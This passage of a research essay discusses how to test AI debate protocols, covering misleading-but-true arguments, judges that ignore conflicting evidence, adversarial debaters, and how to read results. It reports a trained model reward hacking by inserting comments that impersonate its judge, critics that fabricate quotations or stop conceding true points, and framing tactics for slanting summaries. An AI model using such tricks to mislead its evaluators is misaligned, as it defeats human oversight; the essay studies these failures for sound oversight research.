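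Mistakes in the scoring can do the same. An early run in *SciTrue* scored 99.4%. The researchers found this implausible and discovered that the file they had scored used hidden information about the pairs and gave a default answer wherever a model had failed to respond. Before relying on a reader's record, the judge should show the test claims and raw answers to the opponent, who has the best reason to look for such errors.

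## Testing whether the rules let a judge be misled

A whole-text reader can score well on its own test claims and still make the judge's verdicts worse, because the debaters choose what to say about its report. The same is true of tables of labels, random samples and concessions. A designer can only find out whether one of these helps by testing the whole procedure with someone trying to mislead the judge.

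### Misleading a judge with true statements

A dishonest debater can mislead a judge without lying. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Suppose another archive of sixty letters is affectionate, and a debater wants the judge to think it is cold. She can do this in three ways, none of which software would catch by checking her quotations. She can select evidence by quoting only the five letters that don't mention the brother's children. She can frame it by writing that the sister "managed barely a page" each time, when the sister wrote a page to everyone. Or she can omit context by pointing out that there are no letters from one summer without saying that the brother was staying with his sister then.

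Omitted context may be the most common of these, at least in news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) sorted misleading news previews by cause, and missing background was by far the largest category. *RCMN* (2026), a classification of misleading public statements, also includes accurate facts that encourage a conclusion they don't support.

Framing can be harder to catch than omission. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as higher enrolment. Over 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the summaries written for an institution still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, so a check that only counted facts would have passed nearly all of them. But the net share of mentions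 worded in the institution's favour rose by about 20 percentage points on average, for instance through calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Favourable facts also tended to move ahead of unfavourable ones.

A rule that requires a table of all sixty letters prevents a debater from selecting only some of them, but she can still frame the evidence. A designer can make the table itself fairly safe by having software sort the rows by date and by restricting each entry to agreed labels, but the debater can still frame the table in her speech.

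In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) find on theoretical grounds that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a debater's accurate statements convey.

### Judges that see both sides and pick one

An opponent can supply the missing context, but that helps only if the judge takes it into account. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether judges do this, without using debaters. Model judges received a claim with all the evidence the dataset's annotators had collected, and chose between "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". The main set has 285 real-world claims, of which the dataset labels 150 "conflicting", 50 "supported", 50 "refuted" and 35 "not enough evidence". A cherry-pick override occurs when the judge labels a conflicting claim "supported" or "refuted".

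One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

The panel decided by majority and picked a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Xu then tested four newer models one at a time. The standard instructions pushed them strongly towards "conflicting" by listing situations that call for that verdict and giving three worked examples. The neutral instructions only named and briefly explained the four verdicts. The last column shows results, also with the standard instructions, for 100 conflicts that Xu constructed by joining a source that supports a claim to one that refutes it.

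| Judge | Picked a side, standard instructions | Picked a side, neutral instructions | Picked a side, constructed conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 36% |

Some of the judges could recognize the conflict in the evidence. In a fresh session, Xu showed them the same evidence and asked only whether it contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes, with a quotation for each side, on 29 of the 44 claims where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. The other two models failed a check on whether this question worked for them. A judge may therefore be able to quote both sides correctly and still rule as if all the evidence favored one side.

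None of the obvious remedies worked well. In about half of the panel's overrides, one judge had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. The judges' confidence was little help, since it averaged 90% on overrides and 93% on correct one-sided verdicts. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it, it made 17 fewer overrides, but it also called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting.

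These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable for conflicting claims. When two reviewers independently relabelled 20 claims for Xu, they never both marked the same claim as a genuine conflict. Xu also switched the newer models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Even so, the gap between the two sets of instructions is large enough to matter. Anyone testing a procedure should let the judge answer "mixed", explain when to use it, and include texts for which it is the right answer.

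### Writing the claims

The people who write the test claims should not argue any of them. In Ought's experiment, the same expert chose a claim and built the case for it, which probably favoured claims that suited the format. For each of the five kinds of claim that quotations fail to support, the writers should produce about 50 true and 50 false examples. They should also write ordinary claims that a quotation can settle, because a new rule might make judges worse at assessing those. Several people then read each text in full and decide independently which claims are true.

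The test should include some false claims that true statements can make plausible. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news articles into eight types, and several make good prompts for writers. Writers could leave out a comparison, as with the sister who wrote a page to everyone, or omit consequences, other people's views, or who was responsible.

The next step is to check that no quotation settles the claims. For each claim, one person looks for the best supporting passage within the length limit, and another looks for the best opposing passage. Judges who take no further part in the test read both, knowing that someone picked the passages, and estimate how likely the claim is to be true. If their average estimate is between 10% and 90%, the claim counts as a whole-text claim. The search has to cover both sides because a false claim that one quotation can refute belongs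 with the ordinary claims.

### Running the comparisons

Judges then decide the same claims under different rules of evidence. One group gets only quotations. The other groups each get quotations plus one addition, such as a table of labels, letters drawn by software, recorded concessions or a report from a reader of the whole text. No one should judge the same claim twice. A further group should get extra quotations of the same length as the addition, because judges might do better simply from seeing more of the text.

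It also helps to ask judges for their opinion before they see any evidence. Carro and colleagues did this and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Without the starting figure, 57.6% would look barely better than guessing.

Four simpler procedures show where any gain comes from:

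- A single judge sees the best quotations for each side but no debate. If this works as well, the debaters add nothing.
- Several judges do the same and vote, using about as much computation as the debate. For human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges gave a significant gain.
- A consultant presents the same kinds of evidence without an opponent. If an addition works in debate but not here, its safety depends on the opponent.
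- One judge reads everything. If that is affordable and more accurate than the debate, the designer should use it.

Votes should be independent. When similar model judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

The designer should also read some of the judges' explanations to see whether the judges check what the debaters tell them. Elasky and colleagues found that some judges check less when a critic is added. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed from gpt-oss-20B on programming problems, the judge had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% under consultancy but only 16% to 31% under debate. Debate didn't improve that judge's accuracy.

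### Withholding the decisive evidence

Some test cases should lack the evidence needed to decide them. The Tribunal study included such cases, and judges still reached verdicts on some of them. Xu's four newer judges picked a side on 9% to 29% of the claims that the dataset labels as having too little evidence.

To test a claim about a whole text, the designer can change the text so that the claim becomes false. Removing a passage may not do this, because the rest of the text may still support the claim. In the letters example, the designer replaces 25 of the 41 cold letters with warm ones and keeps every letter that the debaters quoted. A new judge then sees the same speeches with a new sample or reader's report from the altered archive. If judges accept "most of the letters are cold" 70% of the time with the original archive and 65% with the altered one, they are mostly responding to the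 speeches.

### Debaters who are trying to win

The designer learns little from these tests if the dishonest debater isn't trying hard. Suppose one argument in 500 contains a trick that fools the judge. A test with 100 debates has only an 18% chance of including the trick at least once. But if the judge's verdicts are then used as a training reward, the debater is rewarded whenever it uses the trick, and learns to use it all the time.

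In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When they also trained the model to act as a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there.

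That is encouraging for debate, as is an earlier result. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. But the critic's behaviour also changed during training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often conceded. But it was rewarded only for opposing them, so by the end it rarely conceded. A designer who has measured how often an opponent contests true and false statements must therefore measure it again after training.

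Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error. This is a serious drawback when the evidence can't be quoted, because an honest opponent may need several sentences to connect scattered details. Against a weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations, which software would have caught.

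The experiment used only maths, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect where there is no objective answer to check against. Elasky and colleagues also leave the question of training open, because they measured how accurate debate verdicts would be as rewards but didn't train a model on them. In three of their five debater-judge pairings, a critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, but debate made no difference in the other two. Their judges could see the whole problem, unlike a judge assessing claims about an archive they haven't read.

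Prompting debaters takes fewer resources than training them, but prompted debaters can be bad at lying. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the instruction in its solution. A designer who can't train debaters should at least tell them the rules and which arguments have fooled the judge before, have them write many versions of each argument, and keep the version the judge finds most convincing. The dishonest debater should also get to choose some of the false claims it defends, since a real dishonest debater would choose its own.

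*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets separate limits on how often a judge accepts false claims and how often a judge fails to accept true ones. The limit on accepting false claims must hold whatever strategy the AI uses. No finite test can establish that it does, but a designer can report the result for the most successful dishonest strategy tested alongside the average.

### Reading the results

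Overall accuracy can hide the failure the test is meant to detect. In the invented results below, the test has 300 ordinary claims and 100 whole-text claims, and half the claims in each group are true. Claims the judge leaves undecided count as not accepted.

| Evidence admitted | Ordinary claims accepted (of 150 true, 150 false) | True whole-text claims accepted (of 50) | False whole-text claims accepted (of 50) | Right, of 400 |
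|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 130 true, 12 false | 10 | 2 | 326 |
| Plus the debaters' own summaries | 132 true, 12 false | 36 | 16 | 340 |
| The same summaries, stricter judge on whole-text claims | 132 true, 12 false | 10 | 2 | 328 |
| Plus letters drawn by software | 131 true, 12 false | 25 | 5 | 339 |

With summaries, overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85%, and accuracy on whole-text claims rises from 58% to 70%. But the judge accepts more whole-text claims, including 16 false ones, up from 2 with quotations only. Its acceptance is weaker evidence that a whole-text claim is true, because it accepts true ones only 2.25 times as often as false ones, compared with five times as often with quotations only.

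The third row shows whether the summaries contain anything useful. The judge gives a probability for each claim, and the designer raises the threshold for accepting whole-text claims until precision is back at 83%. Recall is then 20%, so both figures are the same as with quotations only. On these claims, the summaries only made the judge easier to persuade. With letters drawn by software, recall is 50% at the same precision, so the letters help the judge tell true claims from false ones. Yet by overall accuracy, the letters rank one claim behind the summaries.

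A designer should therefore choose the precision first and compare recall at that precision. The designer should set the threshold on one set of texts and measure the reported recall on another, since Ought's best scores came from settings fitted to the same claims they were scored on.

Recall also needs to be reported separately for each kind of claim. All 16 false acceptances might be claims about absence, in which case the summaries could still be useful for judging tone. Checking this would take more claims than the table has. If a judge accepts none of ten false claims of one kind, the true error rate for that kind could still be as high as about 26%. With fifty such claims, the upper limit falls to about 6%.

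Finally, the designer should recalculate precision for the mix of claims expected in use. If only one whole-text claim in ten were true, precision would be 36% with letters drawn by software and 20% with summaries. Training could lower the share of true claims, because a model rewarded for every accepted claim may learn to make more of the false claims that judges accept.
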